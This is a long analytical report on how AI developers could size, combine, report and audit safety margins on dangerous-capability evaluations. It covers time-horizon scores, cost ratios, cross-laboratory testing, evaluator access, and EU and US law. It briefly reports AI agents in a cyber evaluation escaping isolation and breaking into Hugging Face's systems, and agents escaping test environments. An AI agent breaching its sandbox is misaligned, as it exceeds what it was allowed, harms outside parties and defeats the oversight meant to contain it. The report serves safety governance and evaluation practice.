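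To make monitoring part of the margin, a developer has to decide in advance which findings will lead to action and what that action will be, such as suspending a tool or returning to vetted access. Triggers might include a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests, or an outside team completing a task that the model failed in the developer's own tests. Signatories to the EU Code could take their triggers from the Model Report, which already lists the conditions that would undermine their case for the model's safety. If one of these occurs, they must update the report. Independent evaluators may also find a problem before an attacker does. The Code requires signatories to give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

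The ability to withdraw a model helps only if the developer can use it quickly enough. If an attacker needs ten days with the model to prepare a serious attack, and the developer needs six days to notice, decide and cut off access, the safety factor is 10 / 6, or about 1.7. If the next model halves the attacker's time to five days, the same response is too slow. Withdrawal also works better against attacks that depend on the model at every step than against those that only need information from it, because users keep any working instructions they have already obtained.

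### Starting the clock before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated. Staged access, customer checks and the ability to withdraw a product could not have prevented the harm, because it happened during a test.

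A margin that a developer counts only from release therefore starts too late. The incident is also evidence against the assumption that a model in internal use adds almost no risk. Anterola and colleagues' release multiplier makes this assumption, although their calculation covers only people who deliberately misuse a model. The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk, by contrast, also covers developing and using a model.

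Testing can create some of the greatest exposure, because the developer removes a model's refusals, gives it powerful tools and lets it try many times to find out what it can do. The isolation around the test is therefore also a safeguard, and it needs a margin against the strongest version of the model that the developer plans to run inside it. The developer could start with few tools and no outside connections, and add more only if the results leave enough margin.

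The retest interval should likewise start when the developer tests a model, even if the release comes months later. If a developer tests in March, releases in June and plans its next test for September, it has to allow for six months of change. On METR's fastest trend, that requires a factor of 4.2, whereas counting only the three months after release would give 2.0.

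## Combining the allowances into a decision rule

A developer that has sized an allowance for each source of error and change must combine them into a single alert level, and its method can determine whether a model's score reaches that level. In an illustrative example, the capability threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, and the model scores 8 hours. The developer allows a factor of 2 for test error and 1.5 for under-elicitation. It will test again in three months. If time horizons double every four months, they will grow by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68, before then.

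### One model, two verdicts

The simplest method is to multiply the factors:

```
2 × 1.5 × 1.682  =  5.05
alert level      =  40 / 5.05  =  7.9 hours
```

The model scored 8 hours, so it narrowly fails.

But the test is unlikely to be wrong by its full allowance at the same time as the elicitation is. For independent errors, the usual method is the *root sum of squares*: square each error, add the squares and take the square root. Because the allowances are ratios, the developer first takes their logarithms. It then multiplies the result by the full factor for progress:

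```
√( (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² )  =  √( 0.480 + 0.164 )  =  0.803
e^0.803                   =  2.23
2.23 × 1.682              =  3.75
alert level               =  40 / 3.75  =  10.7 hours
```

The model now passes. Its achieved safety factor is 40 / 8 = 5 with either method, but the required factor differs. Its margin in the aerospace form, which measures how far the achieved factor exceeds the required one, is about −0.01 when the developer multiplies the allowances and +0.33 when it uses the root sum of squares.

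Two developers with the same threshold, score and allowances could still reach opposite verdicts if they combine the allowances differently. To make verdicts comparable, a regulator would need to standardise the method of combining the allowances as well as the allowances themselves.

### How dependence changes the margin

Suppose each of the two error factors is large enough to cover the true error in 19 cases out of 20, and the logarithms of the errors are normally distributed. If the errors are independent, the combined factor of 2.23 also covers the combined error in 19 cases out of 20, and the combined error exceeds the product, 2 × 1.5 = 3, only about once in 80 cases. If the errors always rise and fall together, the developer needs the full factor of 3, because both errors reach their limits in the same cases.

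Errors can also be partly related. If *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the two factors and ρ is their correlation, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for perfectly related, then

```
combined error  =  √( a² + b² + 2 × ρ × a × b )
```

| Correlation | Factor for the two errors | Factor with progress | Alert level | 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.23 | 3.75 | 10.7 hours | Pass |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 4.40 | 9.1 hours | Pass |
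| 1 | 3.00 | 5.05 | 7.9 hours | Fail |

The verdict changes only when the correlation exceeds about 0.96, so a developer that multiplies the allowances is assuming an almost perfect correlation. Some correlation is plausible, however. For example, if many of the test tasks require a web browser and the testers' software handles browsers badly, the choice of tasks and the poor elicitation lower the score together.

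Dependence can also make a margin smaller. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that comparisons between models have somewhat smaller errors than single measurements, because the models' results are correlated. A developer could therefore make a smaller allowance for test error if it measured the distance from a reference model rather than from a fixed number of hours.

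Both formulas give developers a way to shrink the margin. Under the root sum of squares, a developer can split one error into several. For example, splitting a factor of 2 into two factors of 1.41 reduces the combined factor to 1.63. Under multiplication, splitting changes nothing, but each additional source of error raises the total (five factors of 1.5 multiply to 7.6), so a developer that looks for fewer sources gets a smaller margin. Developers therefore need a common list of allowances as well as a common formula.

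### Why expected progress counts in full

Random errors can offset each other. For example, a test may overstate the time horizon by as much as poor elicitation understates it. Expected progress doesn't cancel out like this, because the developer already knows its direction and approximate size.

If the developer wrongly put the factor of 1.68 under the square root with the errors, the total would fall to 2.60 and the alert level would rise to 15.4 hours, so a model that scored 15 hours would pass. After three months of ordinary progress, the developer would have a model at about 25 hours. That leaves a factor of less than 1.6 for all the errors, when the allowance for test error alone is 2.

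Only the uncertainty about progress belongs under the square root. A doubling time as short as three months would make progress a factor of 2, or 1.19 times what the developer expects. Including this uncertainty raises the total factor only from 3.75 to 3.82. The best estimate of the trend can also change. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's November update. Using that estimate would make expected progress a factor of 1.78 and would not change either verdict on the 8-hour model.

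Under-elicitation is harder to classify. Testers seldom bring out more than a model can do, so this error mostly understates capability. If 1.5 is the gap the developer typically finds, it should count in full, like progress, and the required factor is 5.05 even though the errors are independent. If the typical gap is 1.3 and 1.5 is close to the worst case, only the difference between them goes under the square root. The required factor is then about 4.4, the alert level is 9.0 hours, and the model passes. A developer therefore has to state whether each factor is a typical value or a near-worst one. In this example, that distinction matters more than any realistic correlation between the errors.

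### Simulating the errors together

A developer can also simulate the errors by drawing a value for each uncertain quantity thousands of times, with related quantities drawn together, and then taking the percentile it wants from the results.

METR did this in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a measured time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. It repeatedly resampled its data, each time estimating the model's time horizon and the growth rate of time horizons across OpenAI's models. It started the projected growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using similarly capable models internally. The 97.5th percentile of the projected time horizon for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value. METR judged that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, a level it considered too low for the catastrophic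 risks it was assessing.

A simulation covers only the uncertainties that someone puts into it. METR assumed no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also counted cheating as failure and kept seven tasks it had identified as problematic. When it counted cheating as success and removed those tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning. But that upper bound is already higher than the simulated worst case for five months later, even though it includes no future progress. A simulation that started from the more generous scoring would therefore have given a higher worst case.

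Other published work stops earlier. Anterola and colleagues base their harm calculation on a method that calls for simulation, but they postpone that step and publish single estimates. For one type of network attack, they vary the chances of success at two uncertain phases, which gives a success rate for the whole attack of between about 5% and 12%. The low end appears to use both low values and the high end both high values, so the range comes from multiplying extremes. They also add up the harm from different types of attack as if the attacks were independent, although passwords stolen in one can be used to start another. They recommend that later versions represent such links explicitly. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues has a buffer for better prompting and another for additional training, but no rule for combining them with each other or with test error.

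### Fixing one factor by convention

Developers could instead agree on a single safety factor, like the 1.5 that aviation law requires. With a factor of 4, the alert level in the example is 10 hours, and the model passes with a margin of +0.25. This method doesn't require estimating a correlation, and anyone can check the result.

The drawback of a fixed factor is that it covers less error when the developer waits longer to retest. With a factor of 4 and a three-month interval, progress takes up a factor of 1.68, which leaves 2.4 (4 ÷ 1.68) for errors. With six months, progress takes up 2.83 and leaves 1.4. Google DeepMind allows for this problem. In a passage that Stelling and colleagues quote, it says it may test more often or adjust its alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate".

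A combination of the two approaches would probably be easier for several developers to share. They could agree on a fixed factor for errors, such as 3, and multiply it by the progress expected over each developer's own interval between tests. A developer that tested more often would get a higher alert level, and outsiders could check that level using only the interval and the agreed growth rate.

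### Keeping the alert level within the test's range

An alert level is useful only if the test can show when a model reaches it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing evaluations, advises testers to measure ability at the critical level and within a margin of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite at the time. The alert levels of 7.9 and 10.7 hours are below that limit. If the threshold were 400 hours, the factor of 3.75 would put the alert level at 107 hours, which those tasks could not measure reliably. The developer would need to use longer tasks, or act at 16 hours and accept a factor of 25.

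Even below 16 hours, errors can grow as models approach the top of the range. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate. If the test were that uncertain at 10.7 hours, the allowance for test error would have to rise from 2 to 5.5, and the root sum of squares would then give an alert level of about 4 hours. The developer should therefore base this allowance on results near the alert level, not in the middle of the range.

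Near the top of a test's range, better results can even lower a model's score. In a March analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better, but the estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened METR's fitted curve, which pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks. With an alert level of 10.7 hours, the real results would trigger the alert and the improved results would not.

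METR has since added tasks far longer than the original ones in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the 16-hour limit may no longer apply. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal reports that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, roughly the 40-hour threshold in the example.

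### Common faults

Developers count an allowance twice when two factors cover the same change. Suppose the developer based its elicitation factor of 1.5 on the best results outsiders later achieved with older models. If better tools that appeared after the original tests account for a factor of 1.2, the gap at the time of testing was only 1.25. Those tools may also have contributed to the growth trend, since testers use them on new models. If the trend already covers them, the correct product is 2 × 1.25 × 1.68, or 4.2. The alert level rises to 9.5 hours, and the 8-hour model passes. A developer can avoid this mistake by recording what each factor covers and over which dates.

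Caution can also build up unnoticed when several people each add a little. If the testers report an allowance of 2.5 instead of 2, the elicitation team 1.8 instead of 1.5, and the forecasters 2 instead of 1.68, the allowances multiply to 9 instead of 5.05. No single change exceeds 25%, but the alert level falls from 7.9 hours to 4.4. Managers may then relax the rule because it seems excessive, without knowing how much of the caution was deliberate.

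A measurement can be biased towards caution without anyone intending it. In its March analysis, METR found that most reasonable changes to its method lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models. Changing the choice of curve alone lowered them by up to 35%. A 35% reduction would bring the score of the model in the example down to 5.2 hours, and it would pass under either formula. The remedy is for each team to give its best estimate and a range, and for the developer to add caution once, when it chooses how much risk of missing a threshold crossing to accept.

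None of these factors covers unforeseen failures. Under the root-sum-of-squares assumptions, the 8-hour model has about a 1.3% chance of crossing the threshold before the next test. If there is also a 2% chance that something outside the calculation, such as a new training method, pushes it over, the total is about 3.3%. Lowering the alert level cannot bring that total below 2%. The developer can still add a factor for unknowns, set by convention. A factor of 1.5, about the ratio between METR's simulated 13 hours and its limit of 20, would lower the alert level from 10.7 hours to 7.1, but earlier retesting would probably help more against a sudden change.

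The most damaging mistake is to choose the margin after seeing the result. A developer that knows its model scored 8 hours can find respectable reasons to prefer the root sum of squares, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have preferred that method if the score had been 6 hours. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends agreeing on capability thresholds in the design phase rather than debating them during the evaluation. Developers should also agree on the list of allowances, their sizes and the formula in the design phase.

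A developer that fixes the rule in advance can still be tempted to skew the inputs. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits set beforehand can encourage companies to produce low estimates of risk. They suggest dividing an estimate among separate assessors, each of whom judges only one part. For a capability margin, one group could size the elicitation allowance without knowing the model's score, and another could estimate progress without knowing the alert level. If the developer later finds a mistake in its rule, it can report the result under both the original and corrected rules.

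### False alarms and missed crossings

Like a wider guard band, a wider margin lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more harmless ones. Consider two models, both under-elicited by a factor of 1.5. One has a true time horizon of 9 hours and its developer will reach about 15 hours within three months, well short of the threshold. The other has a true time horizon of 24 hours, and its developer will reach 40. With the test error from the example, the chances of a wrong verdict are:

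| Alert level | 9-hour model fails (false alarm) | 24-hour model passes (missed crossing) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 62% | 0.4% |
| 7.9 hours | 25% | 5% |
| 10.7 hours | 9% | 17% |

A false alarm delays a release, costs money and withholds benefits, for example from people who would have used the model to find and repair security flaws. If false alarms are frequent, staff may stop taking them seriously, and managers have a reason to reinterpret the threshold so that fewer models reach it. Anthropic chose not to read its threshold for novel weapons literally because it seemed too broad, though the cause there was the wording rather than a wide margin.

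The harm from margins that are too narrow is harder to see, because a developer may not learn that it missed a crossing. This may have happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is progress at twice the earlier rate. Zvi's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. By Zvi's account, the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when analysts included more of the company's internal models. A safety factor of only 1.2 would have set the alert level at 1.67, and Anthropic would have had to act on the estimate of 1.7.

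Koessler and colleagues describe the choice as one about the ratio of missed dangers to false alarms, and recommend a larger margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. A developer can turn this into a number. Let *R* be the cost of a missed crossing divided by the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the cheaper choice on average when

```
chance of crossing  >  1 / (1 + R)
```

If a missed crossing is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act once the chance exceeds 1 in 20, which is the level of caution behind the factor of 3.75. Other ratios give other alert levels, again with independent errors and progress counted in full:

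| Cost ratio *R* | Highest chance accepted | Required factor | Alert level | 8-hour model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 2.5 | 15.8 hours | Pass |
| 9 | 10% | 3.1 | 12.7 hours | Pass |
| 19 | 5% | 3.75 | 10.7 hours | Pass |
| 99 | 1% | 5.2 | 7.6 hours | Fail |
| 999 | 0.1% | 7.6 | 5.3 hours | Fail |

The last row is the least reliable, because it depends on rare extremes.

Nobody can measure *R* precisely, but the formula can be used in reverse to find the limit on *R* that a decision implies. The 8-hour model has about a 1.3% chance of crossing, so a developer that passes the model is treating a missed crossing as less than about 77 times as costly as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $50 million in delay and extra testing, the implied cost of a missed crossing is below about $3.9 billion. Outsiders can judge whether that figure is defensible for the danger in question, even if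 they could not have calculated the margin themselves.

Published percentiles imply a cost ratio in the same way. METR uses the 97.5th percentile, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 39. For a future biological floor, Anterola and colleagues propose that a developer act when the 90th percentile of simulated uplift exceeds a set ratio, such as two. The 90th percentile corresponds to a cost ratio of only 9, which is hard to defend when the missed danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Some regulators give large accidents more than proportional weight. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely.

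The ratio also depends on the release condition. Because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights, it might reasonably use a ratio of 19 for a hosted model and 99 for a downloadable one. The 8-hour model would then pass for hosted release but fail for release of its weights, even without an extra allowance for how long people would keep using them.

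## Reporting a margin and having it checked

The model that scored 8 hours passed under one way of combining the allowances and failed under another, so an outsider can learn very little from the verdict alone. To check it, an outsider needs the numbers used in the calculation and, for some questions, access to the model.

### A form that a stranger can recompute

The form below contains what a reader needs to repeat the calculation for the 40-hour threshold. The calculation treats errors as independent and counts progress in full. The test details are invented.

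| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit and its source | 40 hours, from the developer's risk model; a best estimate, not a deliberately low figure |
| Unit | Time horizon at 50% success, on a named version of the task set |
| Baseline | The risk model counts harm added to a world without generative AI |
| Model version | Final weights, tested on 1 December 2026 |
| Safeguards during the test | Refusal training removed, filters off |
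| Token budget and tools | 50 million tokens per task; command line, web browser, code execution |
| Trials | 200 tasks, one attempt each; the longest takes a person 60 hours |
| Scoring rule | Automatic check of the end result; cheating counts as success |
| Score | 8 hours (90% range: 4 to 16) |
| Allowance for test error | 2, covers 19 cases in 20; from resampling the tasks |
| Allowance for under-elicitation | 1.5, covers 19 cases in 20; the score already includes a correction for the typical gap |
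| Allowance for progress | 1.68; three months at a doubling time of four months |
| Combination rule | Root sum of squares for the two errors, multiplied by progress; fixed on 1 October 2026 |
| Required factor and alert level | 3.75; 10.7 hours |
| Achieved factor and margin of safety | 5; +0.33 (pass) |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 |
| Void if | The weights change or become downloadable; the elicitation error exceeds 2.3; the doubling time falls below 2.6 months |

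A reader who doubts an entry can replace it and recalculate the alert level. With an elicitation factor of 2 instead of 1.5, the alert level falls to 8.9 hours and the model still passes. With 2.5, it falls to 7.5 hours and the model fails. The verdict changes at about 2.3, the value shown in the last row. The developer can find the limit on the doubling time in the same way, by calculating how fast progress would have to be for an 8-hour model to fail. Readers can use these break-even values to see which disagreements would change the verdict. For example, two experts who put the elicitation error at 1.4 and 1.9 can both accept the verdict without settling their disagreement, because both estimates are below 2.3.

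The elicitation row also has to show that 1.5 is a near-worst case, because the model would fail if it were the typical gap.

The result expires three months after the test because that is the period the progress allowance covers. At the assumed growth rate, the same score would still pass if the allowance covered four and a half months, but not if it covered five. A developer that misses its retest date therefore has a few weeks before the score would no longer pass under the developer's own rule.

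An alert level of 10.7 hours may look far more exact than the evidence behind it. The range in the score row partly addresses this, because a true time horizon between 4 and 16 hours means an achieved factor between 2.5 and 10. The developer can also round the alert level down to 10 hours. Describing the margin as "ample" would hide the size of the uncertainty without reducing it.

In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calculated such ranges by applying a family of statistical models to the results of 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. These ranges cover only chance error, so the other rows of the form still need to be filled in.

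### What existing standards already cover

Developers could build on *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies informed the standard. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, performance, baseline, and interpretation. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For full marks on elicitation, a developer has to describe its prompts, tools and any fine-tuning, and give limits such as the maximum number of tokens.

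These criteria cover most of the upper half of the form. Their nearest equivalent to an alert level is a score that would "rule out" a dangerous ability. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues set this score at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, because science undergraduates score 60%. The developer registers the figure with an outsider before testing. A lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a score of 60% or more means further tests are needed. But the criteria do not require the developer to work out how far 60% is from a dangerous level, or which errors that distance covers. A developer could use STREAM for the test conditions and add the allowances, the combination rule and the expiry date.

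McCaslin and colleagues also say that a report can meet their standard even if the test was badly flawed, provided that readers have enough information to notice. The form has the same limitation, since a developer can fill in every row honestly and still have chosen the wrong tasks.

NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026, and NIST appears not to have published a final version yet. The draft asks evaluators to define what they want to learn and then choose benchmarks that suit that purpose. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, argues that evaluators should measure how reliably a model succeeds as well as its accuracy. This matters for a margin because two models can each solve half of a set of tasks, one by always solving the same half and the other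 by solving each task on half its attempts. An attacker who can try repeatedly will get the second model to solve nearly all the tasks.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which shows how a developer might follow the EU Code, gives the most explicit example of a limit. A model reaches the framework's cyber tier if it succeeds half the time on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours, at a cost comparable to or below that of hiring experts. The framework also schedules lighter tests whenever effective compute doubles and before a model gets new tools, with a full assessment at least every six months in most cases. The summary's only commitment on the margin is to "appropriate safety margins".

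Dividing METR's eight-hour limit by the example's factor of 3.75 gives an alert level of 2.1 hours. Claude Mythos Preview is probably over the limit already, because it solved all six of AISI's cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours or longer. A developer with such a model would need a higher tier before it could report a margin. METR does not claim that its example tiers would keep risk acceptable.

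### What developers leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM: those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. All three reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion, which correspond to the "void if" row.

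A missing row can change what a reader would conclude. OpenAI tested o3 on a multiple-choice virology exam with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. When the exam's makers later required models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden the improvement because both models were near its ceiling. A developer that measured its margin in the easier format would have seen no change, even though the models differed by nine points in the harder one.

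Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report could see that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level.

Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that applying it takes some judgement. They sent their assessments to the three companies for comment before finalising them. Their comparison is more than a year old, and later reports may be fuller. The GPT-5.5 results that Anterola and colleagues collected in 2026 are still unevenly reported. OpenAI gave the number of attempts behind its network-attack result, but its CyberGym score cannot be compared with other companies' scores.

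Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Other companies' models may learn published questions during training, and a question about a pathogen may show an attacker which steps matter. McCaslin and colleagues suggest publishing one sample question with the dangerous parts blacked out. The developer can give the full details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's confirmation in the report. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes another way to deal with models learning the questions in training, a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process images as well as text.

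A developer can publish its margin while keeping the test questions secret. An attacker learns nothing useful from an elicitation allowance of 1.5 or an expiry date in March. The progress allowance is more sensitive because it may reveal a company's plans, which is partly why Anthropic redacted its forecasts. When a forecast is withheld, an outside evaluator could read it and confirm that the published allowance is at least as large as the forecast implies.

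### The same test in different laboratories

Even a carefully reported score may differ when another laboratory repeats the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has measured these differences by having several members test the same models. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its ten members include the EU, Japan, the UK and the US.

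In the first exercise, which SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with downloadable weights. They used public benchmarks, including one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension:

| Institute | Mathematics (%) | Reading (score out of 100) |
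|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked mathematics examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore's first error rate was still nearly three times the American one. The institutes found the cause only after sharing their code and logs. Their software extracted answers from the model's output differently, and they had set different token limits. In the reading test, the American team gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two gave basic instructions.

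The British and American reading scores differ by 9.4 points, although each institute reported a range of less than half a point on either side. Those ranges covered only chance variation within one laboratory's setup. If the threshold had been 80, one institute would have found the model clearly below it and the other clearly above.

Nine participants then ran a larger exercise on AI agents, which Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report. For its cyber part, the testers gave two openly released models sets of hacking exercises and changed one condition at a time. The results bear on several rows of the form:

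- **Token budget.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no further successes.
- **Trials.** On one set of 79 tasks, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others at about half of the tasks. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.
- **Settings.** As testers raised the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the same set fell by 39%. The other model was much less sensitive.
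- **Environment.** The models ran into faults such as missing files or unavailable tools on 13% to 40% of the tasks that they failed.

An international exercise found a limit of 2.5 million tokens sufficient, but AISI found that several stronger models were still improving at 100 million. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may need higher limits. They suggest first testing a comparable model at several limits, then setting the final limit beyond the point where extra tokens stop helping. A developer that copied the 2.5 million figure would under-elicit a newer model.

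The environment faults make a model look weaker than it is. The affected tasks could still be solved by other means, so Seah and colleagues cannot tell how many more successes there would have been without the faults. Testers can read the records of failed attempts and either repair faulty tasks or leave them out. If a developer does neither, its elicitation allowance has to cover the faults.

The scoring row should also name the grader. In the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of private information, two AI models graded the agents' behaviour and people checked the grades. On the French tasks, the AI graders disagreed with the people in 10% and 14% of fraud cases, and in 20% and 34% of cases about sensitive information. Developers who use different graders could therefore report different results for the same behaviour.

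How well safeguards work also depends on the language. One model behaved safely in 57% of tasks in English but only 47% in Farsi. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results also found that agents often left harmful tasks half finished because they handled the translated tools badly. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve. A safeguard margin measured only in English may not hold against an attacker who writes in another language.

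NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) offers independent testers guidance based on this experience. Testers should always score different models' answers by the same criteria, but they may vary the prompts to find the best each model can do. They should record every change they make to a test, the reason for it and its effect. A developer could apply this by reporting two scores, one from a standard setup for comparison with rivals and one from its best elicitation for the margin. The guidance refers testers elsewhere for many of the problems that arise with agents. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so the network has standardised part of the measurement but not how to reach a verdict from a score.

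### Shared reference models

Laboratories can remove some of the remaining difference by testing the same reference model alongside the new one. Suppose laboratory A measures the reference at 5 hours and the new model at 8 hours, while laboratory B, with a weaker setup, measures them at 4 and 6.4 hours. Laboratory A's score for the new model is 25% higher than laboratory B's, but in both laboratories the new model scores 1.6 times as high as the reference. If they agree to count the reference as 5 hours, both report 8 hours for the new model.

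This works only if a setup affects both models equally, but in the temperature results the same change hurt one model far more than the other. Using several reference models from different developers would make such cases easier to notice. Their weights should be downloadable, so that nobody can alter or withdraw them, and their abilities should be close to the alert level. When the reference models become too weak, laboratories can keep the scale continuous by testing the old and new ones side by side for a time.

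Reference models also provide evidence for an allowance. If three laboratories measure the same reference model at 6, 8 and 11 hours, and the developer's own laboratory produced the 6, the developer has reason to think its setup can understate a model's capability by a factor of 11 / 6, or about 1.8.

### Who can check, and with what access

Different parts of the form require different access:

| Checker | Access | What the checker can test |
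|---|---|---|
| Any reader | The completed form | The arithmetic, and the effect of other allowances |
| Outside tester | The public interface | What the model does with its safeguards on |
| Independent evaluator | A version without refusals, its reasoning and the test logs | The score and the elicitation allowance |
| Embedded evaluator or regulator | Internal models, forecasts and records of decisions | Whether the rule came before the score, and whether a stronger model already exists inside the company |

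Testers with only the public interface can easily underestimate a model, because the final score does not distinguish refusal from inability. METR's example framework therefore gives outside evaluators access to the most capable versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to the models' reasoning. This access does not show them when the developer chose its rule. To check that, they need a dated copy of the rule that was given to someone else before the test, or a person inside the company.

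With access to the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, METR could calculate how close the company was to its threshold for AI research. Readers of the public version could not have known this.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. It is unclear how far either company had got by December. Such evaluators could check the rows that nobody else can, but under a voluntary arrangement they may depend on the company for continued access. They would be more useful to outsiders if they were guaranteed the right to publish disagreements. STREAM already asks developers to report notable disagreements about what their results mean.

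### What the law adds

Only public authorities can insist on access. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine them began on 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model itself and restrict access to it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

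Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says that the Office asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models on the market. It was still analysing their answers in early November. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. She also said that the Commission could open investigations.

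The questions she described concern testers, monitoring and incidents rather than safety margins. The Office could also ask about margins, because signatories to the Code must already give it details of them in their Model Reports. Its staff have some practice in testing. *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025) lists the Office as one of three members that ran the cyber tests in the exercise on agents. But its evaluation unit has only 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team of that size could recompute every signatory's form but repeat only a few of the tests behind them, so it would do best to choose models whose margins are thin or whose verdicts depend on one doubtful allowance.

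In the United States, state laws have gone furthest. California's SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks, not to a common minimum standard. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that promises an "appropriate" margin can defend almost any number, even though acting at a factor of 3 would clearly break a promise of 4. A law could remove this advantage by requiring every framework to state a number and a rule, even if developers still chose the number.

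SB 53 may offer a route to a shared form for reporting margins without a new law. A clause that METR quotes requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If NIST or the international network adopted a form for margins, developers would have to explain how they had responded to it.

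New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Anterola and colleagues cite the same definition of catastrophic risk for New York and California, so a developer could derive one limit for both states. Illinois requires audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its rule only if the rule is specific. If the framework contains no numbers, the auditor can confirm little more than that the developer recorded a reason.

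None of these laws sets a common minimum margin. Some people would see that as an advantage, because companies can end up doing no more than a minimum requires. Aircraft makers have a reason to stay close to the required factor of 1.5, since spare strength adds weight. AI developers would likewise have a reason to release a model as soon as it met the minimum.

Anterola and colleagues reply that a common floor should leave each company free to set a stricter level internally. They also argue that standards are already under downward pressure because outsiders cannot compare thresholds. A company can release quickly while claiming commitments similar to its competitors', and competitors then feel pressure to match it. A floor with a shared method of measurement would limit this pressure. They concede that enforcing the floor needs an oversight body that can audit companies and impose consequences.

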